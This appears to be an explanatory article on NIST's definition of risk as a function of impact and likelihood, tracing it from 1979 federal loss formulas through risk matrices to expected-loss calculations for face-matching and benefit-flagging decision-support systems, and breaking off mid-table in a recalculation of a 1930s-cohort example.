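# Risk as a function of impact and likelihood in automated decision-making: NIST's definition and its alternatives

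## What NIST means by risk

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards and guidance, treats risk as typically a function of how much harm an event would do and how likely the event is. The definition comes from the security of government computer systems. In 2020, researchers at the University of Calgary applied it to automated decision-making, where software recommends a decision and a person must choose whether to accept it. In 2023, NIST included a version of it in its guidance on artificial intelligence. Standards bodies, regulators and scholars of risk also use other definitions, and the choice of definition can change which of two dangers is rated as greater.

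At a border checkpoint, a traveller places a passport on a reader and looks into a camera. Software compares the live face with the photograph on the passport's chip and displays "match". An officer glances at the screen, accepts the result and lets the traveller through. The software is a decision-support system, which means it recommends a decision that a person may accept, check or reject. The officer, who receives the recommendation and decides, is the operator. The traveller is nearly always the person named in the passport. Occasionally, an impostor presents someone else's passport, the software still displays "match", and the officer accepts the result. The event in this example is a wrong recommendation that someone acts on.

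The impact of the event is the harm that follows from it, which depends a good deal on who got through. A man who borrows his cousin's passport to take a job does less harm than a man wanted for murder.

Likelihood is how probable the event is, and it can't be determined from the software's test results alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software wrongly passes one impostor in 100 and that the officer always follows it. If one traveller in 10,000 at an airport is an impostor, a million travellers include 100 impostors, and one of them gets in. If one traveller in 100 at a land crossing is an impostor, a million travellers include 10,000 impostors, and 100 get in. The event is a hundred times as likely at the land crossing, even though the software and the officer's habits are the same, because the base rate (the share of travellers who are impostors) is a hundred times as high.

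### Two inputs and an open function

NIST's public glossary of terms from its publications lists more than two dozen definitions of *risk*, many of them near-duplicates. The most common definition describes risk as "a measure of the extent to which an entity is threatened" by a possible circumstance or event. This measure is "typically a function of" the adverse impacts that would arise if the event occurred and "the likelihood of occurrence".

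In this definition, "extent" makes risk a matter of degree, so risks can be compared and ranked. "Entity" means that a risk is always a risk to somebody. At the checkpoint, that could be the country that an impostor enters, the border agency whose reputation suffers, or the genuine traveller whom the software fails to recognise. In some publications, NIST adds a note on whom to count, which covers an organisation's operations (including its image and reputation), its assets, individuals, other organisations and the nation. In a document on privacy engineering, NIST widened "entity" to "entity or individual".

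Impact is conditional on the event, so an assessor has to rate how bad the event would be if it happened and account for its rarity only in the likelihood. Someone who lowers the impact of admitting a wanted murderer because it rarely happens, and then also enters a low likelihood, has counted the rarity twice.

Then there is the word "function". In mathematics a function is a rule that gives one output for each combination of inputs. With I for impact and L for likelihood, NIST's definition amounts to

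R = f(I, L)

and it does not specify f. One candidate is the product, I × L. Another is a table in which a level of impact such as "high" and a level of likelihood such as "low" lead to a level of risk. A third is a worst-case rule, which sets the risk equal to the impact of anything that can happen at all, so that likelihood matters only when it is zero.

These rules give different results, as a second event at the checkpoint shows. The software fails to recognise a genuine traveller, and the officer sends her to a slow manual inspection. Suppose this happens to one traveller in 50 and has an impact of 10 on some common scale, while admitting an impostor happens once in 100,000 travellers and has an impact of 10,000.

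- By the product, the needless inspection carries a risk of 0.2 and the impostor a risk of 0.1, so the inspections are the bigger problem.
- By the worst-case rule the impostor comes first, at 10,000 against 10.
- A table might well return "moderate" for both, since one event is frequent and mild and the other rare and severe.

An agency could adopt any of the three and still follow NIST's definition. The word "typically" also allows for a third input, or for cases where either impact or likelihood is left out. The definition does not require risk to rise with likelihood, though probably no one would choose a rule where it fell.

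A sensible reason to leave f open is that an organisation with years of incident statistics and one with only its staff's opinions can use the same vocabulary, each with a rule its data can support. As a result, two organisations can both comply and still rank the same two dangers in opposite order. Anyone who wants a number or ranking must add something to the definition. NIST's guide to risk assessment adds scales of levels, and the Calgary researchers added a formula for expected loss, which weights each outcome's loss by its probability.

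### Where the wording comes from

NIST's use of risk goes back to FISMA, a federal information security law that required NIST to write standards for sorting government systems "according to risk levels", in the words of a NIST bulletin (2006). The first of these standards, FIPS 199 of February 2004, has agencies label each system low-impact, moderate-impact or high-impact for confidentiality, integrity and availability. These labels rate impact but not likelihood, although the law called for levels of risk.

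The second standard, FIPS 200, includes likelihood in its definition of risk. NIST published it in March 2006 as *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems*. As reproduced in NIST's glossary, the definition describes risk as "the level of impact" on an organisation or on individuals from running an information system, given a threat's potential impact and its likelihood. The wording is awkward because impact is both an input and the result, and a reader could reasonably wonder whether risk is a separate quantity or just adjusted impact.

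The later wording, in NIST's Special Publication 800-30 Revision 1, *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), avoids this. It defines risk as a measure of how far something threatens an entity, and impact is only one factor in it. It also widens the source of danger from a threat to an information system to any "circumstance or event". The definition can therefore cover cases where nobody has attacked a computer, such as an officer letting an impostor through.

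NIST may not have coined the phrase. A companion publication, SP 800-39, uses the same wording, which NIST credits in the glossary to CNSSI 4009, the glossary of the government's Committee on National Security Systems.

In 2016 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, used nearly the same sentence in Circular A-130, its policy on how agencies manage information. It changed "adverse impacts" to "the adverse impact, or magnitude of harm". The edit is small, but "magnitude" encourages readers to think of harm as an amount that could be quantified. NIST then adopted OMB's version in its own documents, including SP 800-53 Revision 5, its large catalogue of security and privacy controls. The definition hardly changed in substance from 2012 to SP 800-53 Revision 5, and risk remained an unspecified function of impact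 and likelihood.

### Other definitions in the same glossary

NIST also has a second, substantially different definition of risk. In its documents on enterprise risk, which deal with how senior managers weigh computer risks alongside financial and other ones, it defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". In SP 800-221 and NISTIR 8286, NIST traces that wording to Circular A-11, which is mainly about preparing the federal budget and comes from OMB, the same White House office that supplied the other definition.

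The two definitions differ considerably. "Effect of uncertainty on objectives" includes neither an event nor a likelihood, and the effect need not be bad. If a border agency aims to clear each traveller within a minute and new software might make the queue either much faster or much slower, both possibilities are part of the risk. Under the SP 800-30 wording, only the slower queue is. In one document, NISTIR 8053, NIST connects the two definitions with a note that people often express risk as a combination of an event's consequences and their likelihood. On that reading, impact and likelihood are a common way to express risk, but the definition itself is broader.

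NIST has not settled on a single definition of risk. Volume 1 of SP 800-160, its guidance on engineering secure systems, uses the "effect of uncertainty" definition from a vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), while Volume 2 uses the impact-and-likelihood definition.

A few technical documents depart further from the usual definition. NISTIR 7435, on scoring software vulnerabilities, defines risk as the relative impact that an exploited vulnerability would have in a user's environment, and leaves out likelihood. SP 800-38C, on a method of encryption, defines risk as "the highest acceptable probability" that a forged message passes verification. This definition leaves out impact, and the probability is a limit that a designer sets in advance, whereas risk in the usual definition is a quantity that an assessor estimates. Each definition makes sense in its own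 setting. The encryption designer cannot know what future messages will contain, and so can set a limit only on the probability. But readers have to check what "risk" means in each NIST document.

NIST is revising SP 800-221. The draft of 22 October, *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), proposes that organisations feed their registers of technology risks into a single profile for the whole enterprise. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) states that the aim is to express these risks in financial, mission and reputational terms that executives can compare with non-technical ones, and sets a deadline of 7 December for comments. The aim is demanding because risk has several definitions.

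### The definition for artificial intelligence

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that design, deploy or use AI systems. It covers machine-based systems that generate "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", including the face-matching software at the checkpoint. Its chapter on risk, *Framing Risk* (2023), defines risk in two parts, which come from different traditions.

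The first part defines risk as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the magnitude or degree of its consequences. NIST adapted this from ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, and adds that the consequences may be positive, negative or both. The second part applies "when considering the negative impact of a potential event". It defines risk as a function of the harm that would arise and the likelihood of occurrence, and its source is Circular A-130. The AI framework drops the word "typically" from A-130's statement that risk "typically is" a function of these two inputs. NIST has therefore committed itself more firmly to two inputs for harm from AI than it had for computer security, but neither part of the definition specifies how to combine them.

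NIST gave its reason for counting good consequences as part of risk in the *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021), an outline it circulated for comment. The paper defined risk only as the composite measure. NIST acknowledged that some people count only bad outcomes, but chose the broader sense because it fitted the goal of using AI to achieve positive ones. That argument is about what AI is for and does little to show that gains and harms belong in one measure. The final version also includes the A-130 sentence, which gives readers who care about harm a separate definition.

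At the checkpoint, the composite measure includes the minutes that correct matches save for hundreds of thousands of travellers, as well as harms such as the admission of an impostor. The harm function includes only the impostor and the needless inspections. A manager who offsets the harm with the time saved could therefore report a low risk, while a colleague who counts only the harm could report a high one. NIST partly guards against this by writing "negative risk" where it means harm alone. It also asks organisations to count harm to individuals, groups, communities, society, the environment and the planet, as well as to themselves.

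In the concept paper, NIST also named effects that are long-term, systemic, improbable and very large among the special difficulties of AI, and suggested an emphasis on managing the aggregate risk from them. This bears on the function NIST left open, because multiplying impact by likelihood and applying a worst-case rule give the most different results for such effects.

The framework also "does not prescribe risk tolerance", by which NIST means an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. Tolerance depends on the setting, the law and industry norms, and NIST says that where no guidelines exist, the organisation should define a reasonable level itself. A border agency could follow every step and calculate that one impostor per million travellers gets in, but the framework would not establish whether that rate is acceptable. NIST does come close to setting a limit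 in one passage. It says that where severe harm is already happening, significant harm is imminent or "catastrophic risks are present", organisations should safely stop developing and deploying the system until they can manage the risk well enough. It does not specify how likely a catastrophe must be before the risk counts as present.

NIST acknowledges that the inputs may be hard to obtain. Measurements in a laboratory may differ from what happens in use. The company that built the software may measure risk differently from the agency that runs it, or may not disclose its method. NIST also notes that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low. This reminder is useful because people often enter "low" when they have no data.

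### Where the revision stands

As of early December 2026, the 2023 definition is still current. NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, but has not published a draft. The only specific instruction NIST reports for the revision comes from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directs it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The definition of risk mentions none of these, so the instruction gives no reason to expect the definition to change. NIST has meanwhile been adding to the framework, most recently with an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

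Some newer NIST documents use the term "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence". A November 2026 draft on attacks against machine-learning systems, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), refers to "SI systems". The new term comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September, which replaces the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines the new term as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, namely machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. Technology companies usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond any human's. NIST has adopted the new name inconsistently, and its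 topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last edited the day after the order, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old title. Under the order's definition, the face-matching software at the border is also super intelligence, and its risk is still the same function of impact and likelihood.

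## Rating likelihood and impact by levels

NIST's definition leaves open how to combine impact and likelihood, and one option is to rate both in words instead of numbers. An assessor might rate the likelihood as "low" and the impact as "high", then read the level of risk from a table called a risk matrix. People who favour this method say that organisations rarely have the data to estimate probabilities reliably. They also want different assessors to reach the same answer and auditors to be able to retrace it. Federal guidance on computer security first expressed risk in dollars and gradually moved to levels.

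### Annual loss in dollars

The National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (FIPS 65, 1979) advised federal agencies to estimate how much each mishap at a computer centre would cost and how many times a year it would happen. Multiplying the two gives the annual loss expectancy (ALE), which the Bureau also called annual loss exposure. The Bureau, which later became NIST, adapted the procedure from the work of Robert Courtney of IBM. The term predates FIPS 65, as the Bureau's *Guidelines for Automatic Data Processing Physical Security and Risk Management* (1974) has a section on it.

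The Bureau chose dollars because it knew of no better common measure for damage to people, equipment and services. Courts, it noted, award money for mental anguish as well as for physical damage. Few agencies could state exact costs or frequencies, so the Bureau had them round both to factors of ten. An impact of $10 has the index i = 1, $100 has i = 2, and so on up to $100 million at i = 8. A frequency of once in 300 years has the index f = 1, once in 30 years has f = 2, and so on up to 100 times a day at f = 8. The impact in dollars is then 10^i, the yearly frequency is 10^(f − 3) / 3, and their product is

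ALE = 10^(f + i − 3) / 3

The Bureau showed how to estimate a frequency without any records. In its example, anyone who knows about a weakness in a payment system can redirect other people's cheques to their own address. If one or two hundred people know, the Bureau suggests estimating one theft every three years (f = 3). If the number is closer to a thousand, or if managers tolerate some dishonesty, it suggests one every 100 days (f = 4). If each theft costs $10,000 (i = 4), the ALE is $3,333 in the first case and $33,333 in the second, so an opinion about the staff's honesty can change the ALE tenfold.

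A dollar figure is useful mainly because a manager can compare it with the price of a remedy. In another of the National Bureau of Standards' examples, a safeguard that costs $10,000 a year cuts expected losses by $34,000, for a net saving of $24,000. A more thorough one costs $17,000 and cuts losses by $42,000, for a net saving of $25,000. The extra $7,000 raises the net saving by only $1,000. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* still teaches readers to calculate expected losses by multiplying the loss from a single incident by the number of incidents expected in a year.

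### Three levels and a multiplication

The first edition of SP 800-30 moved to levels. In *Risk Management Guide for Information Technology Systems*, Stoneburner, Goguen and Feringa (2002) defined only high, medium and low impact because their guide discussed impact in general terms. They noted that some harms, such as lost public confidence, have no specific unit of measurement. They acknowledged that levels rank risks and show where to act first, but make it hard to judge whether a safeguard is worth its cost. Numbers allow that comparison, but their meaning may be so unclear that someone has to interpret them in words.

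Likelihood is high when an attacker is highly motivated and sufficiently capable and the controls against the attack are ineffective. It is medium when the attacker is motivated and capable but the controls may stop the attack, and low when the attacker lacks motivation or capability or the controls are strong. High impact includes death or serious injury, medium impact includes lesser injury, and low impact covers the loss of some assets or a noticeable effect on the organisation's work.

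Stoneburner and colleagues then gave each level a weight and multiplied.

| Likelihood | Low impact (10) | Medium impact (50) | High impact (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (1.0) | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Medium (0.5) | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| Low (0.1) | 1 | 5 | 10 |

A score above 50 means high risk, a score above 10 and up to 50 means medium risk, and a score from 1 to 10 means low risk. Only one of the nine combinations is high risk. A medium likelihood of someone's death scores 50, so it is a medium risk.

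An assessor assigns a weight of 0.5 without counting anything, by judging that an attacker is motivated and that the controls might stop him. The weights still look like probabilities and costs, which makes the method resemble the 1979 formula.

### The argument for levels

The 2012 revision dropped the weights, replaced the multiplication with tables of words, and defended levels more fully. Suppose an agency is about to buy a system that nobody has used yet. Without incident records, it could only guess at probabilities. NIST argues that levels and a few factors may be enough at this stage, so that assessors do not have to supply more detail than their information supports. It also warns that a numerical assessment loses much of its rigour when subjective judgements are hidden in it.

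Levels can help assessors agree, but only if each level has a clear definition or a good example. NIST concedes that otherwise, experts who rely on their own experience may give quite different ratings. NIST wants different experts to get the same result from the same data, which it calls reproducibility. It also wants this year's assessment to be comparable with last year's, which it calls repeatability.

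Assessors write a reason beside each likelihood and impact rating and use a fixed table to combine the ratings, so that others can audit the result. An inspector who thinks an impact should have been rated "high" can find the entry, read the reason, change the rating and see whether the risk changes. They could check a dollar figure this way only if someone had kept all the calculations behind it.

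Rating by levels also has drawbacks, some of which NIST acknowledges. With so few levels, many risks share a rating, so an organisation can't easily rank them. A risk matrix can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one. As a partial remedy, NIST offers scores from 0 to 100 alongside the words. "Moderate" covers 21 to 79 on that scale, while "very high" covers only 96 to 100.

### From threat to risk in the 2012 guide

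NIST offers its tables as examples that organisations may alter. An organisation that uses them unaltered works through these steps:

1. Identify the threat source, meaning whoever or whatever could cause the harm. It may be an attacker, a user who makes a mistake, failing equipment or software, or something external such as a flood.
2. Identify the threat event, meaning what the source could do or set off. The assessor also notes how good the evidence is, from "confirmed" (the organisation has seen it happen) down to "possible" (a somewhat credible source has described it).
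3. Look for vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that would let the event do damage, and for standing conditions that make damage more or less likely, such as a building on a flood plain.
4. Rate the likelihood that the event starts.
5. Rate the likelihood that the event, once started, does harm.
6. Combine those two likelihoods into an overall likelihood.
7. Rate the impact.
8. Combine the overall likelihood with the impact to get the level of risk.

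For accidents and errors, the assessor can choose the level in step 4 by counting occurrences per year. More than 100 a year is very high, 10 to 100 is high, 1 to 10 is moderate, fewer than one a year but more than one every ten years is low, and anything rarer is very low. Step 5 has no such figures, so the assessor chooses among phrases ranging from "highly unlikely" to "almost certain".

In the table for step 6, the rows show the likelihood that the event starts, and the columns show the likelihood that it then does harm.

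| Event starts | Harm: very high | Harm: high | Harm: moderate | Harm: low | Harm: very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very high | Very high | High | Moderate | Low |
| High | Very high | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Moderate | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Low | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low | Very low |
| Very low | Low | Low | Low | Very low | Very low |

Organisations may combine the two likelihoods by another rule if they state it. NIST suggests taking the larger, the smaller, or a weighted average, or using only one of the two. If an event is almost certain to start but highly unlikely to do harm, its overall likelihood is "low" by the table, "very high" if the organisation takes the larger likelihood, and "very low" if it takes the smaller. NIST says the choice should reflect an organisation's attitude to risk and uncertainty, so a cautious agency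 and a bold one may properly rate the same facts differently.

On the impact scale for step 7, negligible effects are rated very low, limited effects low, serious effects moderate, and severe or catastrophic effects high. Several severe or catastrophic effects at once are rated very high. Harm to individuals is rated high rather than moderate if it involves loss of life or life-threatening injury.

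The last table gives the risk.

| Overall likelihood | Impact: very high | Impact: high | Impact: moderate | Impact: low | Impact: very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very high | High | Moderate | Low | Very low |
| High | Very high | High | Moderate | Low | Very low |
| Moderate | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Very low |
| Low | Moderate | Low | Low | Low | Very low |
| Very low | Low | Low | Very low | Very low | Very low |

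The risk in this table is never higher than the impact. The two are equal when the likelihood is high or very high, and the risk can be lower when the likelihood is lower. A mild harm therefore stays a low risk however often it happens, whereas under the 1979 formula every occurrence would add to the risk. NIST recognises the problem and says that several moderate risks may together amount to a higher one. It allows an organisation to treat repeated harm as one event and rate the cumulative impact.

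### Why an attacker has no frequency

The yearly counts in step 4 apply only to errors, accidents and acts of nature. For a deliberate attacker, the scale has only phrases such as "highly likely", because an attacker decides whether to act. NIST bases the rating on intent (what the attacker wants and how much he minds being discovered), capability (his skill and resources) and targeting (how specifically he has singled out the organisation). An attacker probably won't attack an organisation if he knows he can't succeed, expects to gain nothing or has no interest in it.

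Past attacks are evidence about future ones, but they don't give a stable rate because attackers, unlike floods, may respond to defences. NIST calls this "threat shifting": an attacker may wait, pick a weaker target, bring more resources or change method. Suppose a benefits agency caught 40 forged claims last year and then installed software to detect that kind of forgery. The forgers may give up, or they may learn what the software detects and send something else. Since the 40 claims were made before the software was installed, somebody has to judge what the forgers will do next.

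NIST describes likelihood as a score that assessors assign from evidence, experience and expert judgement, not as a likelihood in the strict statistical sense. Assessors have the most room for judgement with the most skilled attackers, whose work an organisation may never notice. NIST reports that some organisations assume such an attack is certain to come sooner or later, while others assume that an event nobody has seen is unlikely. Two assessors with the same evidence could therefore choose ratings at opposite ends of the scale, and their written reasons would show the disagreement without resolving it.

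### A system that flags benefit claims

The 2012 tables can also be applied, with some difficulty, to a decision-support system. In an invented example, an agency receives 100,000 benefit claims a year, and its software flags 2,000 of them as fraudulent. A caseworker, the operator here, sees each flag and can stop the payment. Caseworkers accept 90 per cent of flags. The agency wants to rate the risk that an honest claimant loses her benefit.

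The threat source is hard to classify. NIST's list includes software that fails in unusual conditions and users who make mistakes in their everyday work. A wrong flag from software that is working as designed isn't quite either, so the assessor enters both the software and the caseworker. NIST also has a scale for how far the effects of an error spread, but it measures the share of the organisation's computer resources involved. A wrongly stopped payment damages no computers, so it would rate "very low". The assessor records that rating, although neither of the combining tables uses it.

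The threat event is the wrong flag. The agency reinvestigates 200 flagged claims chosen at random and finds that 60 were honest. If 30 per cent of all flags are wrong, that makes about 600 a year. This is well over 100, so the likelihood that the event occurs is very high.

The main vulnerability is that nobody checks a caseworker's decision before the payment stops. The agency has planned a second review but hasn't begun it, and caseworkers can phone a claimant if they have doubts. On NIST's scale, a planned control with a weak substitute already in place suggests high severity.

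The assessor next rates the likelihood that a wrong flag does harm. Caseworkers accept 90 per cent of flags, but that figure covers correct and incorrect flags together. They might reject wrong flags more often, because a careful reading may show that the claim is honest, but the agency hasn't recorded how often they reject them. The assessor judges that harm is "highly likely" and enters "high". In the first table, "very high" and "high" combine to give an overall likelihood of "very high".

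To rate the impact, the assessor imagines a claimant who falls behind on her rent while she appeals. The harm is significant but not life-threatening, so the impact is moderate. The risk table gives a moderate risk.

| Entry | Rating | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Threat source | Software and caseworker | Judgement |
| Wrong flags | Very high (about 600 a year) | Measurement of a sample |
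| Severity of the vulnerability | High | Judgement, from the agency's procedures |
| Harm after a wrong flag | High | Judgement, with a measured acceptance rate for all flags |
| Overall likelihood | Very high | Table |
| Impact | Moderate | Judgement |
| Risk | Moderate | Table |

An auditor who disputes these ratings should focus on the impact. If she lowers the likelihood that a wrong flag causes harm from high to moderate or low, the risk is still moderate. It falls to low only if harm is highly unlikely. But if she raises the impact to high because some claimants need the money for insulin, the risk becomes high.

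The same stability can hide improvements. Suppose that caseworkers accept wrong flags as often as other flags, so that 540 honest people a year lose their payments. The agency then retrains its staff, who now accept only 20 per cent of wrong flags, and the number falls to 120. Harm after a wrong flag is now unlikely, but the risk is still rated moderate, so a manager who looked only at the final rating would conclude that the training had achieved nothing.

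The rating also depends heavily on what the assessor treats as the event. If the event is the whole year's 540 lost payments, the impact could reasonably be high, since the agency exists to pay people who qualify. The likelihood is ambiguous, because the yearly total is almost certain to occur, which is very high on NIST's scale, but it occurs once a year, which is moderate. Either rating leads to a high risk if harm is almost certain, as it is when the event consists of lost payments. The agency can therefore report a moderate risk per claimant and a high risk per year from the same data, and a reader needs to know which one it has reported.

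The 1979 method would instead estimate the yearly loss in dollars. If each lost payment costs $1,000 and there are 540 a year, the nearest frequency is once a day (f = 6), the impact index is i = 3, and the ALE is about $333,000. Without the rounding it would be $540,000. With either figure, the agency could decide whether a second review at $150,000 a year was worth buying, which it couldn't do with a rating of "moderate". It would also have to defend the $1,000 estimate, which may count the missing money but not the eviction.

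### Catastrophes and the boardroom

NIST wrote its impact scale for organisations that depend on computers. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) adapted it for AI systems that could harm a whole society. They kept the scale close to the original, but changed "Nation" to "Nation or society as a whole" and added a list of factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society. They wrote the paper for users of NIST's AI framework, which they thought presented catastrophic risks mainly as a challenge and gave little detailed guidance on them.

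Barrett and colleagues worry that a single general-purpose system may serve many sectors and fail in all of them at once, and that harms to individuals can add up to a catastrophe. If every benefits agency in a country bought the same flagging software, one fault could stop payments everywhere, but an assessor at any one agency might see only her own 540 claimants. The added factors prompt her to look beyond her own agency. Barrett and colleagues accept that nobody may yet be able to measure the probability or consequences of such events. They ask users to at least document how they looked for them so that someone else can check, which is also the auditor's argument for levels.

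Their change affects only the impact, however, so an organisation that keeps NIST's other tables may still rate the risk of a catastrophe as only moderate. Under those tables, an accident expected less than once in ten years has a very low likelihood of occurring, whether it is expected once in 11 years or once in 10,000. If such an accident would almost certainly cause harm, its overall likelihood is low, and even with a very high impact the risk is moderate.

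Witte's draft revision of SP 800-221 aims instead to present technology risks to executives in financial, mission and reputational terms. NIST's 2012 guide already allows a risk to have several values, one for each type of impact. For the benefits agency, the financial risk might be low, because it can repay the claimants cheaply. The risk to its mission might be moderate, and the risk to its reputation might be high if a newspaper reports on the woman who lost her flat. An executive can compare these ratings with other departments' if they all use the same definitions. To compare the risk from the flagging software with a leaking roof that will cost $200,000, she needs a dollar figure, as agencies did in 1979.

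## The expected loss from accepting a recommendation

The federal formula of 1979 multiplied the cost of a mishap by its yearly frequency. In 2020, researchers at the University of Calgary's Biometric Technologies Laboratory applied much the same idea to a single recommendation from a decision-support system. Lai, Oliveira and colleagues (2020), in *Risk, Trust, and Bias*, quote NIST's definition from a draft of SP 800-53 and write it as

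Risk = F(Impact, Probability)

They then interpret F for automated decisions as the impact of accepting the system's decision, "magnified by the likelihood of its correctness or incorrectness". "Magnified" is an odd word, because multiplying a cost by a probability can't make it larger. In their worked example, they multiply the cost of each outcome by its probability and add the results to get the expected loss, which is the average loss over many cases. An officer who accepts a single "match" loses either nothing or a great deal, so the loss in any one case differs from the average.

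### Accepting and rejecting, right and wrong

A recommendation can be right or wrong, and the operator can accept or reject it, so there are four outcomes. Accepting a right recommendation or rejecting a wrong one leads to the correct decision. The other two outcomes, accepting a wrong recommendation and rejecting a right one, do harm.

The harm from accepting a wrong recommendation depends on what the software recommended. For a checkpoint, Lai and colleagues set the loss at 10 for admitting an impostor and 1 for inconveniencing a genuine traveller. The table is based on these values and on the assumption that an officer who rejects a recommendation does the opposite.

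| Recommendation | Officer accepts | Officer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| "Match", right | Genuine traveller passes: 0 | Genuine traveller inspected: 1 |
| "Match", wrong | Impostor enters: 10 | Impostor stopped: 0 |
| "No match", right | Impostor stopped: 0 | Impostor enters: 10 |
| "No match", wrong | Genuine traveller inspected: 1 | Genuine traveller passes: 0 |

Losses are measured in multiples of the harm that one needless inspection does to a traveller, not in money. A risk of 0.02 per traveller is therefore as bad, on average, as one needless inspection for every 50 travellers.

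This scheme assigns no loss to correct decisions. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), which describes software for testing speaker-recognition systems, makes the same simplification and notes that it loses no generality. That is true for choosing between accepting and rejecting, since the choice depends only on the difference between the losses from each. But the simplification can understate the total loss an agency should expect, because correctly stopping an impostor also takes officers' time.

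### From outcomes to a formula

Suppose the officer accepts every recommendation, and let g be the share of travellers who are genuine. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostors whom the software wrongly takes for the person in the passport. Multiplying it by the share of impostors, 1 − g, gives the share of all travellers who are impostors and get in. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine people whom the software fails to recognise. Multiplying it by g gives the share of all travellers whom the officer inspects needlessly. Each share then takes its cost:

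Risk = cost of a false match × FMR × (1 − g) + cost of a false non-match × FNMR × g

Lai and colleagues calculate the expected loss separately for groups of people, such as everyone born in the same decade, because the error rates and the share of impostors may differ between groups. They call the result the risk of a bias, meaning the risk associated with a given attribute.

The formula doesn't account for officers who notice a false match after the software has accepted it. If officers caught half of the false matches, the first term would be half as large. The formula also assigns the same loss to every impostor, regardless of how dangerous they are. Using the average loss across impostors solves this only if the software is equally likely to accept harmless and dangerous ones. If the most dangerous impostors have the best disguises, they will make up a larger share of false matches than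 of all impostors, and the average will be too low.

*Machine Reasoning to Assess Pandemics Risks* (Lai and Yanushkevich, 2020) applies the same NIST-based definition to an outbreak of COVID-19 on the aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt, but it calculates only likelihoods. The risks it lists are the infection rate and the two error rates of the tests. For example, it reports that 158 of 283 volunteers who wore face covers had COVID-19 (56 per cent), compared with 80 of 99 who did not wear them (81 per cent). To calculate risk as the paper defines it, the ship's captain would also need a value for the impact of leaving an infected sailor among his crewmates and another for the impact of isolating a healthy one.

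### An experiment with 1,199 faces

A month before *Risk, Trust, and Bias*, the Calgary group published an experiment in *Assessing Risks of Biases in Cognitive Decision Support Systems* (Lai, Oliveira and colleagues, 2020). It used FERET, a collection of 14,126 photographs of 1,199 people taken between August 1993 and July 1996. FERET lists each person's gender, decade of birth and ethnicity, which makes it easy to compare groups. A ResNet-50, a common type of neural network for images, turned each photograph into a set of numerical features. A final layer, which the researchers trained for the task, then picked the person who best matched those features. Its first choice was right 91.63 per cent of the time.

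At this stage the formula had no base rates. The researchers simply multiplied each error rate by its cost and added the two. With both costs set to 1, they got

- for women, 0.1233 + 0.0003 = 0.1236
- for men, 0.0749 + 0.0001 = 0.0750

where the first number in each sum is the false non-match rate and the second is the false match rate. For everyone together, the figure was 0.0942. Lai and colleagues suggest that the network did worse on women because about 64 per cent of the people in the data were men. That is plausible, but they did not test it by, say, retraining the network on equal numbers.

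Each of these sums is twice the expected loss at a checkpoint where half of the travellers are impostors. Strictly, the sums are not expected losses themselves, because one error rate is measured among genuine people and the other among impostors. Women still have a higher risk than men whenever the two groups have the same losses and base rate, because their rate is higher for both errors. With the later formula, losses of 10 and 1, and 90 per cent genuine travellers, the risk is 0.111 for women and 0.068 for men.

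The network failed to recognise 3.57 per cent of bearded people and 9.76 per cent of those without beards, but its false match rate was 0.07 per cent for the bearded and 0.01 per cent for the others. If 90 per cent of travellers are genuine, bearded people carry the lower risk unless the loss from a false match is more than roughly 900 times the loss from a false non-match. An agency worried about queues could therefore rank the two groups in the opposite order from one worried about bombers, even with the same test results.

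Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, doesn't show this. It was 96.15 per cent for people with beards and 91.34 per cent for people without, however dangerous anyone thinks bombers are. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that accuracy is a form of expected loss in which the two kinds of error count equally. Judging criminal sentencing software by its accuracy therefore treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. They had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At two of the three, accuracy was the most common measure of systems that sort cases into two classes, and more than half of the relevant papers used it.

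The main argument for including costs explicitly in the formula is that people who decline to choose a cost ratio have usually chosen one anyway, often 1 to 1. When the right ratio is unknown, Flores and colleagues propose averaging the loss over a range of ratios that people in the field consider plausible. If border officials agree that a false match is between 10 and 100 times as bad as a false non-match, they can conclude, without settling on one number, that the network in the Calgary experiment was safer with beards.

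However, the experiment is a poor guide to real borders. The network chose among people it had been trained to recognize, so the test had no stranger holding a stolen passport. Each wrong choice counted as only one false match out of more than a thousand possible ones, which probably explains why the false match rates are so low. Some groups, including Pacific Islanders and people born in the 1920s, had no errors, so the formula gives them a risk of exactly zero. They probably had no errors because the database included very few of them.

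### The 1930s example, recalculated

Both papers illustrate unequal costs with people born in the 1930s, whose false non-match rate was 0.0208 and whose false match rate was 0.0012. A false match costs 10 and a false non-match costs 1, but both papers mistakenly pair the cost of 10 with the false non-match rate.

| Formula | As printed | With each cost on its own error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without base rates | 10 × 0.0208 + 1 × 0.0012 = 0.2092 | 10 × 0.0012 + 1 × 0.0208 = 0.0328 |
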